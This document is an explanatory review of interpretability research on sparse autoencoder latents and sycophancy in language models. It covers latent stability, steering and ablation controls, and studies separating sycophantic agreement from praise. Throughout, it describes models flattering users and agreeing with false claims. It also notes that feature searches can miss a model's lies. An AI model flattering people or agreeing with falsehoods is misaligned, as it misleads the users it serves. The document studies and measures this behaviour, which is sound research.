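Two SAEs can share no latents in a region and still capture the same information. Imagine that the activations for some topic fill a plane. One SAE has three directions in the plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either SAE can reach every point in the plane by adding positive amounts of its three directions. But the closest directions from the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would count no latents as shared.

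Something like this seems to happen in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 GPT-2 SAEs to estimate how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75%. Many latents reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few were in between. The study used a different model and a smaller dictionary than Paulo and Belrose did, and required only the decoder directions to match, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

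The unstable latents tended to occupy the same region of the activation space in every run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions from one SAE worked almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that many of these latents divide up the same information in different ways, and that random noise doesn't fully explain them.

They also removed latents from the reconstruction. Unstable latents are active less often, so the team removed four of them for every stable one. Removing stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases. A latent for sycophantic praise looks more like the stable kind, but confirming that would require training the SAE again.

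### How a general flattery latent could develop gaps

The number of latents in an SAE also affects what each one means. In a hypothetical example of feature splitting, a small SAE has one latent for flattery, while a larger SAE has separate latents for flattering a ruler, a business plan and a poem. The language model may represent these kinds of flattery separately, or the larger SAE may have split them only because it had more latents available.

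Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the larger SAE keeps its general flattery latent, with direction $g$, and the model adds a perpendicular direction $c$ whenever the thing being flattered is a poem. The activation for "Your poem is a masterpiece" is then $g + c$. The SAE could describe it with two latents, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could also use a single combined latent:

$$g + c = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{g + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

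The fraction is a direction of length 1, so the total strength is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. The poem latent has absorbed the general one, which now stays off whenever somebody flatters a poem but still activates for other flattery.

Suppose 30 out of 100 flattering replies are about poems. A researcher watching the general latent would miss at least those 30, even if all its top examples were flattery. Ablating that latent would leave flattery of poems intact, because the combined latent also contains $g$. The researcher might conclude that the model flatters poets in some other way, when it uses the same direction for all flattery.

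Paulo and Belrose mention a real case of this kind from earlier work by Chanin and others. A latent for words beginning with L can fail to activate on "lion" because the SAE also has a latent for that word. More training data doesn't reliably reduce this absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had less of it than their large-data SAE.

The sarcastic praise latent in Claude 3 Sonnet came from the 34-million-latent dictionary, while the sycophantic praise latent came from the smallest one. The model may well separate sincere from sarcastic praise, since doing so would help it predict the next line. But finding the two latents in dictionaries of different sizes doesn't show whether the boundary between them exists in the model or was created by the SAE.

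### Could some features be atomic?

If SAEs of different sizes always divided the model's activity differently, it would be hard to argue that any particular latent matched one of the model's own features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes a test for whether basic features underlie these divisions. It assumes that the model builds each activation from a few items, called atoms, in a large fixed list. It proves that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, any shorter list that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many items per activation.

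They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. This person could invent one word, "sidewalktree", to keep their vocabulary small. But describing a tree in a field would then take that word plus another meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once the person also sees one without the other.

Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than there are atoms. According to the theory, they should still recover the most common atoms, as long as about the right number of latents are active at once and no two atoms always occur together. Larger SAEs should keep these atoms and add rarer ones. For one typical spread of atom frequencies, the number of atoms an SAE is proven to recover grows only with the square root of its number of latents, so an SAE with four times as many latents is guaranteed to recover only twice as many atoms.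 In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the proof guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. Embedding models are language models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers, often for use in search.

Many latents in a small SAE should have counterparts in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five larger SAEs, again with a similarity threshold of 0.7.

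If the features are in the language model, SAEs trained on different texts should also share many latents. Between pairs of datasets, 26–59% of the latents overlapped. The overlap was never more than 15% with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. This makes it less likely that the SAEs shared latents simply because the datasets were very similar.

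Finally, a broad latent lost through splitting should return if the SAE becomes large enough. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that recognise words beginning with "a", and narrower ones for "ab" or "ap". As the SAEs grew, recognition of the broad category got worse, then improved. The drop disappeared when the team let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones, so too sparse a setting may cause much of the observed splitting. In the flattery example, this would mean that the model had a general flattery direction all along, and that a larger or less sparse SAE could show it again.

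These results are encouraging, but they come from embedding models rather than chatbots, and the examples concern spelling, cities and species. A latent can also persist without being one of the model's basic features. Latents for common words might persist even in an untrained embedding model, so these tests also need a random control. Some latents are clearly not atomic. One in the 4,096-latent SAE was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which the largest SAE separated.

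### A description can be useful without being the only one

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model truly uses. A position on a map can be described by distances north and east or by distances along two diagonal roads, and both descriptions work although neither is the only correct one. A latent that reliably detects flattery could likewise be useful even if another SAE would have divided the activations differently.

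Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that papers should report how closely SAE features from different training runs agree, alongside how well the SAEs reconstruct the model's activations. An earlier version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), reports that suitable designs, such as TopK, and suitable training can produce high agreement. This doesn't necessarily contradict Paulo and Belrose, since the amount of overlap between runs varies so much with the settings.

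Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer seed-dependent latents. This suggests that, at least in GPT-2, one could discard many of these latents with little loss in reconstruction.

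The lack of uniqueness matters more for some claims than for others. If changing the activation along a direction makes a model flatter its user, that direction has this effect regardless of how someone found it. A claim such as "the model has seven deception features" depends much more on the SAE, because training it again or changing its size could give a different number.

Claims that a feature is absent are the most vulnerable. Paulo and Belrose recall an early hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and then verify that it would never lie. Searching one SAE can't verify that, because about a third of an SAE's latents were missing from eight other SAEs trained on the same data. If none of the SAE's deception latents is active during a conversation, the model may be honest, or it may represent the lie in a direction that the SAE did not learn.

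## Do the features drive the behaviour they are named after?

A latent that makes a model flatter people when researchers push it hard may play little part in the model's everyday flattery. Three claims about a latent are easy to confuse: that it is active when the model flatters someone, that forcing it up makes the model flatter people, and that removing it during ordinary use reduces the model's flattery. Only the third claim means that the latent helps cause the flattery users receive, and steering the latent upwards doesn't test that claim.

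### Why a steering effect isn't enough

Suppose a model flatters whenever its activation extends at least 1 unit along some direction $e$, and in an ordinary flattering reply it extends 1.5 units. Suppose also that an SAE latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with $e$, and that the latent's strength never exceeds 1 in normal text. The latent then supplies at most 0.2 of the 1.5 units. Ablating it leaves at least 1.3, so the model still flatters.

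In a neutral reply, the latent is off and the activation extends only 0.1 units along $e$. Clamping the latent at 1 raises this to 0.3, which doesn't change the reply. Clamping it at 5 raises it to 1.1, and the model starts to gush. Templeton and colleagues clamped the sycophantic praise latent at five times its observed maximum, so their result could come from a latent like this one or from one that is a main cause of Claude's flattery.

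Large pushes also produce activations that the model never computes by itself. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model whose activations have an average length of about 840 on the tokens it writes. If we add a perpendicular push of length 1,000, the new length is

$$\sqrt{840^2 + 1000^2} \approx 1306$$

The activation is now about 1.55 times as long and points roughly 50 degrees away from its original direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a ratio of 1.57 and the same angle. Training never prepared the later layers for such activations.

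Ablation can also mislead. If two latents each supply enough of the flattery direction, removing only one changes nothing, even though the model uses both. If an ablation damages the model so badly that it can't write a sensible reply, flattery will fall along with its other behaviours.

A good study needs controls for these problems. One control is to push the model equally hard in random directions, since any large push changes the text somewhat. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this to Qwen, its vocabulary became about a third less varied. Another control is ablation at normal strength, which removes only what the latent itself contributes. Researchers also need to check that the model can still do unrelated tasks and write normally. Automatic checks for loops and very short replies aren't enough, because some sets of steered replies passed them with a vocabulary only about a third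 as varied as usual.

### Sycophancy vectors from labelled examples

Researchers were steering sycophancy before the Claude study, using directions built from examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wrote each multiple-choice question out twice, ending once with the letter of the sycophantic answer and once with the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activation at the letter in both versions and averaged the difference over many questions:

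$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a_i^{\text{syc}} - a_i^{\text{other}} \right)$$

The two versions differ only in the last letter, so most of the question's content cancels out. To steer the model, the researchers added or subtracted $v$ at every token after the user's prompt. Llama 2 7B Chat agreed that eating only dessert for every meal was a great idea when they added $2v$, and declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted $2v$.

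The scores are less clear-cut than this example. On 50 new multiple-choice questions, the 13B model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.56, but adding it also lowered it, to 0.60. When a system prompt asked for sycophancy, adding the vector again lowered the probability, from 0.67 to 0.63. For the other six behaviours in the study, such as refusing requests, adding the vector without a system prompt raised the score.

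Adding the vector made the 7B model's open-ended answers more sycophantic, and subtracting it made them less so. GPT-4 rated the answers' sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and the average was 0.26 with the vector subtracted, 0.58 without steering and 1.26 with it added. Even the highest average was near the bottom of the scale. Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model to choose sycophantic answers to the multiple-choice questions, and its open-ended rating fell to zero. Choosing the letter next to an agreeable answer is evidently a different behaviour from flattering somebody in prose, so an intervention can affect one without the other.

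They also tested general ability with 570 questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test, each cut down to two options. The 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering, 0.64 with the sycophancy vector added and 0.58 with it subtracted. The team considers such changes insignificant. But guessing scores 0.5 on this test, so subtracting the vector, as a developer would to make the model less sycophantic, removed more than a third of the model's margin over guessing.

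Unlike ablating a direction, subtracting a vector applies the same push to every token, including those where the model was representing nothing sycophantic, and can drive the activation well below its normal range. The experiment shows that pushing against this direction can reduce sycophancy, but not how much of the original sycophancy came from it.

Anthropic's work on persona vectors, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in 2025, also uses directions in activation space to monitor and control character traits, including sycophancy. Success with these vectors is evidence that a trait researchers chose in advance has a usable direction, but it doesn't validate any SAE latent with the same name.

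*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes an attempt to connect the two kinds of direction. The researchers built a sycophancy vector for Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, and asked the model whether everyone should eat candy for every meal. It normally said no. With the vector scaled to a length of 100, it said yes in slightly garbled English. At 120, its text broke down into fragments and blank lines, so the usable range was very narrow.

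They then approximated the vector with three latents from an SAE, none of them obviously about flattery. One was most active on answers, some of them wrong, another seemed to respond to repeated phrases, and the last was active after the answer to a multiple-choice question. Steering with this combination was weaker than steering with the vector, and one reply opened with words of agreement but didn't agree: "Yes, I agree that eating candy for every meal is not a good idea". For two Gemma models, they found no small set of latents that reproduced the effect of the sycophancy vector.

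### Retraining a few per cent of the neurons

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, changed a small part of the model's weights, which steering leaves alone. They ran SAEs on several layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, then trained a probe to detect sycophantic replies from the latents. They used the SAE's decoder to translate the probe's weights back into the model's coordinates and picked the coordinates with the largest weights, about 3% of the total. The paper calls these neurons, although its description suggests that they are coordinates of each layer's input and output.

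The team then fine-tuned the model on straight answers to leading questions, allowing only weight changes that involved the chosen coordinates. An extra loss term penalised the model for moving too far from its original predictions.

They tested the models on three older sets of questions, where the score is the percentage of times the model prefers the sycophantic answer:

| Questions about | Gemma-2-2B before | Gemma-2-2B after | Gemma-2-9B before | Gemma-2-9B after |
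|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology research | 91% | 50% | 99% | 83% |
| Philosophy | 90% | 50% | 99% | 61% |
| Politics | 50% | 80% | 74% | 86% |

In O'Brien and colleagues' results, sycophancy fell a lot on two sets and rose on the third, the political questions, although they write that it fell there too. On a separate benchmark, both models copied the user's position less after training but accepted delusional statements slightly more.

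The two scores of almost exactly 50% also need explaining. A model might score 50% on a two-option question because it ignores the user's opinion or because it can no longer tell the options apart. A test of general ability would help distinguish these explanations, but the team doesn't report one. They also didn't train a random 3% of the coordinates for comparison. They did repeat the procedure with a probe on the raw activations instead of the SAE's latents, and the pattern on the three sets was broadly similar, so the SAE may not have been essential.

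Even with those controls, the experiment wouldn't show that the chosen coordinates had caused the sycophancy, because fine-tuning can give them a new function. Changing a small set of weights may correct the behaviour even if it originally came from elsewhere in the model.

### The dispute over steering with latents

The results so far concern a few behaviours. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts taken from the automatic descriptions of latents in public SAEs for Gemma 2. They steered the 2B and 9B chat models at two layers each while the models answered ordinary instructions.

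A language model judged each reply from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept ($c$), whether it followed the instruction ($i$) and whether it was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

and counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent, relevant reply with a weak trace of the concept gets 1.5. The lowest score above zero is 1, so a method that averages 0.165 can have had at most about one reply in six that scored anything.

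To compare the methods at their best, the team tried 14 steering strengths per concept for each method, picked the strength that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half. They also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, scored as the probability that it ranks a passage with the concept above one without it.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
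|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was far ahead, and a simple difference of averages beat the latents at both detection and steering. Choosing a latent by how well it detects the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A latent can therefore be active when its concept is present without pushing the model's output towards that concept.

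Arad, Mueller and Belinkov offered an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering, If You Select the Right Features* (2025). They gave each latent an input score, for how well it matches patterns in the text the model reads, and an output score, for its effect on what the model writes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite the paper's finding that a latent rarely scores high on both. Automatic descriptions cover only the input side. On this account, the latents in AxBench did poorly in part because nobody had chosen them for their effects.

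Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which often name particular words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents in Gemma-2-9B that were active on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They dropped tags with few posts and latents with a low output score, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate clamping value for each latent.

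On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model and the latents between 0.14 and 0.19. Prompting was still better overall, but the gap between latents and prompts had mostly closed on the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appears.

Better labels were only part of the reason. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure also found better latents, since the ones it selected steered better than randomly chosen ones even under their old automatic descriptions. Filtering by output score made only a modest difference, although Arad's explanation suggests it should matter a great deal. In this experiment, a close match between a latent and a set of human tags was already a fairly good sign that the latent would steer.

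The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from a large list of automatically generated descriptions, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches they could find. Together, the results suggest that a typical labelled latent steers badly but a well-chosen one steers quite well. Steering strength probably doesn't explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept.

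Neither study provides much evidence about sycophancy. The judge checks whether a concept appears in the reply, which works for a topic like baseball. But a flattery latent could pass by making the model write about courtiers, without making it more agreeable to its user. Both studies also only amplify latents, so they don't test whether a latent contributes to what the model does without steering.

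### A label can name the context and miss the effect

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give examples of latents whose labels fit the text that activates them but don't predict the effects of steering. They asked small chat models open-ended questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" and looked for latents that were more active in the typical answers than in recipes or repair instructions. One latent in Qwen was most active in replies such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...", so they called it "AI self-disclaimer".

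If the label described the latent's effect, pushing it up should give more disclaimers and pushing it down should give fewer. The team asked Qwen questions about its identity and counted:

| Push along the latent's direction | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Increasing the "disclaimer" latent removed the disclaimers. At a strength of +500, Qwen wrote like a philosopher, claiming to be "deep in contemplation and introspection". Only 12 of the 96 replies at this strength were free of heavy repetition, so much of the change is the model's output breaking down.

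A latent in Gemma-2-2B, also labelled as being about disclaimers, is a cleaner case. A moderate push downwards reduced the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as expected from the label. But it also raised the share written in a collective "we" from 6% to 100%, which nobody could have guessed from the label. The text was almost as varied as normal, and 89% of the replies passed the repetition check.

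These examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The team screened 50 Qwen latents for the same pattern and found no other convincing case, but the screen had little chance of finding one because Qwen's text tends to degenerate before its style changes. The labels also came from the models' own replies, and a label based on a broad body of text might have mentioned the other style.

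The study also gives an example of latents that can substitute for each other. Pushing any one of three Qwen latents down by 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Pushing all three down together sometimes produced recipes with the right layout but nonsense in place of the ingredients, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". Such placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the team pushed equally hard in random directions and none of 360 when they pushed down other sets of three latents. Testing the three latents only one at a time would have wrongly suggested that recipes don't depend on them.

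The size of the push explains part of this effect. Three pushes together are larger than one, and in Llama-3.1-8B a single latent pushed down with the same total force damaged the text about as much as three did. But at that force, the single latent made 12.5% of the unrelated replies degenerate, while random directions made none of 120 degenerate. A latent can thus have a far stronger effect than a random direction and still disrupt tasks unrelated to its name. Showing that a latent controls flattery therefore requires comparing it with random directions and checking what else it changes.

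Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call their downward pushes "suppression". Like subtracting a sycophancy vector, these pushes go far beyond setting a latent to zero, so they don't show what the latent contributes at its normal strength.

### Can we predict the side effects?

Researchers usually find side effects by steering a latent and checking what else changed, which is slow for millions of latents. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict these side effects from measurements taken before steering, including how often a latent is active, which others are active alongside it, and how close its direction is to its neighbours'.

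Duan steered 300 latents in each of four models and measured stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently steering a latent changes the scores for the next token, where 1 means it changes them in the same way in every context. Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output. In all four models, the forecasts did better than ones based only on how often or how strongly a latent is active.

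Duan then used the forecasts to pick one group of latents that should steer cleanly and another that should steer messily, and tested both on new text. In GPT-2, the predicted-clean latents were more stable (0.61 against 0.54) and had less collateral (3.5 against 4.0). In Pythia they improved only on stability, and in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B only on collateral. Each group had only 25 to 32 latents. Crowded neighbours best predicted collateral in GPT-2, while the size of the latent's direct effect on the next-token scores best predicted it in Llama. Switching to an SAE with four times as many latents for the same Llama model moved the benefit from collateral to stability.

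Stability differed much more between models than between the clean and messy groups. It was above 0.8 in Pythia, the smallest model, but only about 0.2 in Llama and Gemma, even for the latents that Duan expected to be clean. In those two models, the same small push changed the next-token scores quite differently across contexts. Duan's pushes were much weaker than those in most steering demonstrations, and a stronger push might have a more uniform effect. But if a latent's effect depends this much on context at low strength, a demonstration on a single prompt, such as "Stop and smell the roses", is weak evidence of what the latent does in other conversations.

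## Does a sycophancy feature track sycophancy?

A latent can change a model's behaviour and still have the wrong name. One labelled "sycophancy" might instead respond to flattering words, to agreement of any kind, or to false statements, all of which are common in sycophantic replies. To find out which, we need test cases in which these occur separately.

### Four prompts that separate the possibilities

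| | The user writes | The model replies | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Translate "Your wisdom is boundless, my emperor" into French. | An accurate translation | No |
| B | What do you think of my first poem? (It is clumsy.) | "It's a masterpiece." | Yes |
| C | I think 18 − 12 is 5. Am I right? | "Yes, that's right." | Yes |
| D | I think 18 − 12 is 6. Am I right? | "Yes, that's right." | No |

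A true sycophancy feature should be active on replies B and C and inactive on A and D. A latent for flattering words would be active on A and B, and a latent for agreement would be active on C and D. Replies C and D have the same wording, so a latent can respond differently to them only if the model represents whether the user's claim is true. The examples that most strongly activate the sycophantic praise latent in Claude 3 Sonnet are mostly fictional flattery, which resembles A, so they don't show whether the latent is active on C.

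A latent for false statements could still pass, since it would be active on C and perhaps on B. We can detect it by adding a fifth prompt that only asks for 18 − 12 and writing the false answer "5" into the conversation ourselves. That answer doesn't please anyone, so a sycophancy feature should be inactive.

C counts as sycophancy only if the model would have got the sum right without the user's suggestion. Otherwise, the user's opinion may be good evidence, and *BASIL* (2025) points out that a model that changes its answer after hearing from the user may be updating rationally. Yang and colleagues take a related distinction from a benchmark called SycEval. In progressive sycophancy, giving in to the user leads the model to a correct answer, while in regressive sycophancy it leads the model away from one. A latent for deference might be active in both kinds.

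Researchers often choose "sycophancy latents" with far less checking than this. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) searches Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, for the word "sycophantic" and takes the 50 latents per model whose descriptions fit best. In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025), a language model uses a latent's description and top tokens to decide whether it is related to sycophancy. The grading prompt in *Less is Enough* (2026) lists several signs of sycophancy, such as repeating the user's view or giving different users opposite answers, and a latent doesn't need to show all of them. The prompt also includes an instruction not to be "too mean". Any of these methods could select a latent that is active on A and B, or on C and D.

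### Agreement and praise have different directions

The model may represent B and C separately, in which case no single feature would be active on both. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models represent three behaviours separately: sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise (telling the user something like "You are fantastic").

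They used nine datasets. One has 8,000 rows of simple arithmetic, and the other eight have about 4,000 rows each on topics such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise, so a reply could be both wrong and full of praise. To rule out ignorance as the reason for a wrong reply, they kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable answer, even when they reworded the question.

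For each behaviour, they took the average activation on replies that showed it and subtracted the average on replies that didn't. They measured how well the resulting directions separated the two kinds of reply using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which AxBench also used for detection. Random guessing scores 0.5. Suppose three sycophantic replies score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and two honest ones score 0.5 and −0.3. Pairing each sycophantic reply with each honest one gives six pairs. The sycophantic reply scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

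In Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. In these layers, the model represented whether the reply agreed with the user, but not yet whether it was right to agree. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. In layers 20 to 30, the AUROC for telling the two kinds of agreement apart was above 0.97. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both in all layers, with a similarity below 0.2. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

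They also steered the models along each direction. Because of the filter on questions, the unsteered Qwen model agreed with essentially all the true claims and none of the false ones. Pushing it towards sycophantic agreement made it accept false claims while barely changing the other two behaviours. An earlier version of the paper summarises such results as the size of the intended change divided by the size of the unintended changes:

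| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 23.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 |
| Genuine agreement | 17.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Sycophantic praise | 22.4 | 11.5 | 36.8 |

A ratio can be large even if both changes are small. The earlier version also tests Qwen3-30B on questions that people often get wrong, with the user suggesting a false answer, such as that a secret military base lies beneath Denver Airport. Without steering, the model agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of cases. Subtracting 32 times the sycophantic agreement vector lowered this by 4.5 percentage points, and adding the same amount raised it by 2.9. Genuine agreement changed by at most 0.2 points, which gives a ratio of about 26, but the model was still sycophantic in roughly 45% of cases after the subtraction.

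The names of these directions also need checking. Vennemeyer and colleagues don't distinguish between deserved and undeserved praise, so their praise direction may represent praise in general. They varied the wording and included lookalikes such as "perfectly adequate", so the direction is less likely to be just detecting particular words. The praise in their examples is also aimed at the user or the question, whereas *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise from models is about the quality of the user's work, as in B.

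The sycophantic agreement direction might partly represent falsehood, because agreeing with a false claim means saying something false. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) raises this problem with another study, which found attention heads that seemed to serve both sycophancy and lying. That study identified the heads by contrasting correct with incorrect opinions, so the heads probably reflect truthfulness. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

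If sycophancy has several directions, it may seem odd that earlier researchers could steer it with one. Suppose agreement has direction $a$ and praise has a perpendicular direction $p$, both of length 1. A dataset that mixes the two equally will give a vector along

$$\frac{a + p}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Pushing along it increases both behaviours, although the model represents them separately. Success with a general "sycophancy vector" is therefore weak evidence that the model has a general sycophancy feature.

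### Facts and opinions, in two models

Agreement may come in several kinds. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong opinion and the assistant takes a neutral position. In both, the user then objects with one of the same ten phrases, and the assistant gives in if it then takes the user's side.

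The team generated 3,000 conversations of each kind and had Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B write the final reply. GPT-5 labelled the results, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 88%. After balancing for length, each dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations. The team trained a probe on one kind and tested it on both:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B (AUROC) | Llama-3.1-8B (AUROC) |
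|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, a probe for one kind of sycophancy works nearly as well on the other. In Llama, much of the accuracy disappears.

Steering gave a similar result. Gemma's steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. Llama's had a similarity of −0.11, and each worked better on its own kind. The factual vector could change the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for the opinion vector. The opinion vector could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, compared with 19 for the factual vector. Each Llama vector still affected the other kind even though the two were nearly perpendicular,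 so cosine similarity doesn't fully predict what a vector will do.

The team used this difference to reduce sycophancy further. When they steered Llama with a single vector built from both kinds of example, they could at best lower factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% without spoiling too many replies. With two vectors at separately chosen strengths, they reached 9% and 7%.

Baez and colleagues warn that the datasets may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, despite their controls for topic, length and phrasing. They suspect this because factual steering had a weaker, less regular effect in Llama. They also tested only one model from each family, and the models differ in size, so we can't say whether the families differ in general. But the result is a good reason to repeat the label test for each model. In Gemma, a latent that passes the test on facts might well pass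 on opinions too. In Llama, somebody could validate a latent on arithmetic, call it "sycophancy" and miss most of the cases where the model gives in on politics.

### Latents that follow degrees of flattery

The directions discussed so far came from labelled examples. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE latents that become more active as sycophancy increases. This is stricter than requiring only that a latent be more active on sycophantic replies than on neutral ones.

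They had a model answer a question from a user who had described themselves, for instance as a liberal politician from Seattle. The model then rewrote its answer to be more sycophantic, and rewrote the result twice more in the same way. It also rewrote the original answer three times in the opposite direction. This gives seven levels, from −3 to +3. Let $\bar{a}_j^{(\ell)}$ be the average activity of latent $j$ at level $\ell$. The team kept a latent as a sycophancy latent if

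$$\bar{a}_j^{(0)} \le \bar{a}_j^{(+1)} \le \bar{a}_j^{(+2)} \le \bar{a}_j^{(+3)}$$

and used the corresponding rule on the negative side to find latents for rejecting the user. They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, using Goodfire's SAE with 65,536 latents.

A simple classifier using only the selected latents sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the text, was 60–64% accurate. A classifier without the new selection rule also reached 98.3% on the original kind of question, but fell to between 90.0% and 96.7% on three new topics. The classifier using the selected latents stayed at 98.3% or above on those topics.

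To reduce sycophancy, the team set the selected latents to zero. The model then averaged 0.33 on a benchmark that measures behaviors such as excessive validation, where lower is less sycophantic. It scored 0.43 with a persona vector and 0.33 with the better of two system prompts that discouraged sycophancy. However, the result from zeroing latents was the best of ten versions of the method, scores varied widely across the 50 test scenarios, and the comparison doesn't include the unsteered model.

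An appendix to the paper is more informative about what the latents represent. A language model rated the replies from 0 to 4 on seven qualities, and the team calculated how strongly each rating correlated with the total activity of the selected latents. They repeated the calculation with random sets of latents. The table shows five of the seven:

| Quality of the reply | Rating at level 0 | Rating at level +3 | Correlation with selected latents | Correlation with random latents |
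|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 1.20 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Positive sentiment | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Submissive language | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Conforming to the user's beliefs | 1.56 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Failing to correct the user | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The selected latents track flattery and have essentially no relation to agreement. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that they track sycophancy rather than surface features, but this seems true only of sycophancy expressed as effusive praise. Of the four prompts, the latents might activate on B but probably not on C. When the team asked for more sycophancy, the model's rewritten replies contained more praise and, if anything, conformed less to the user's beliefs, so the method had little opportunity to find latents for conformity.

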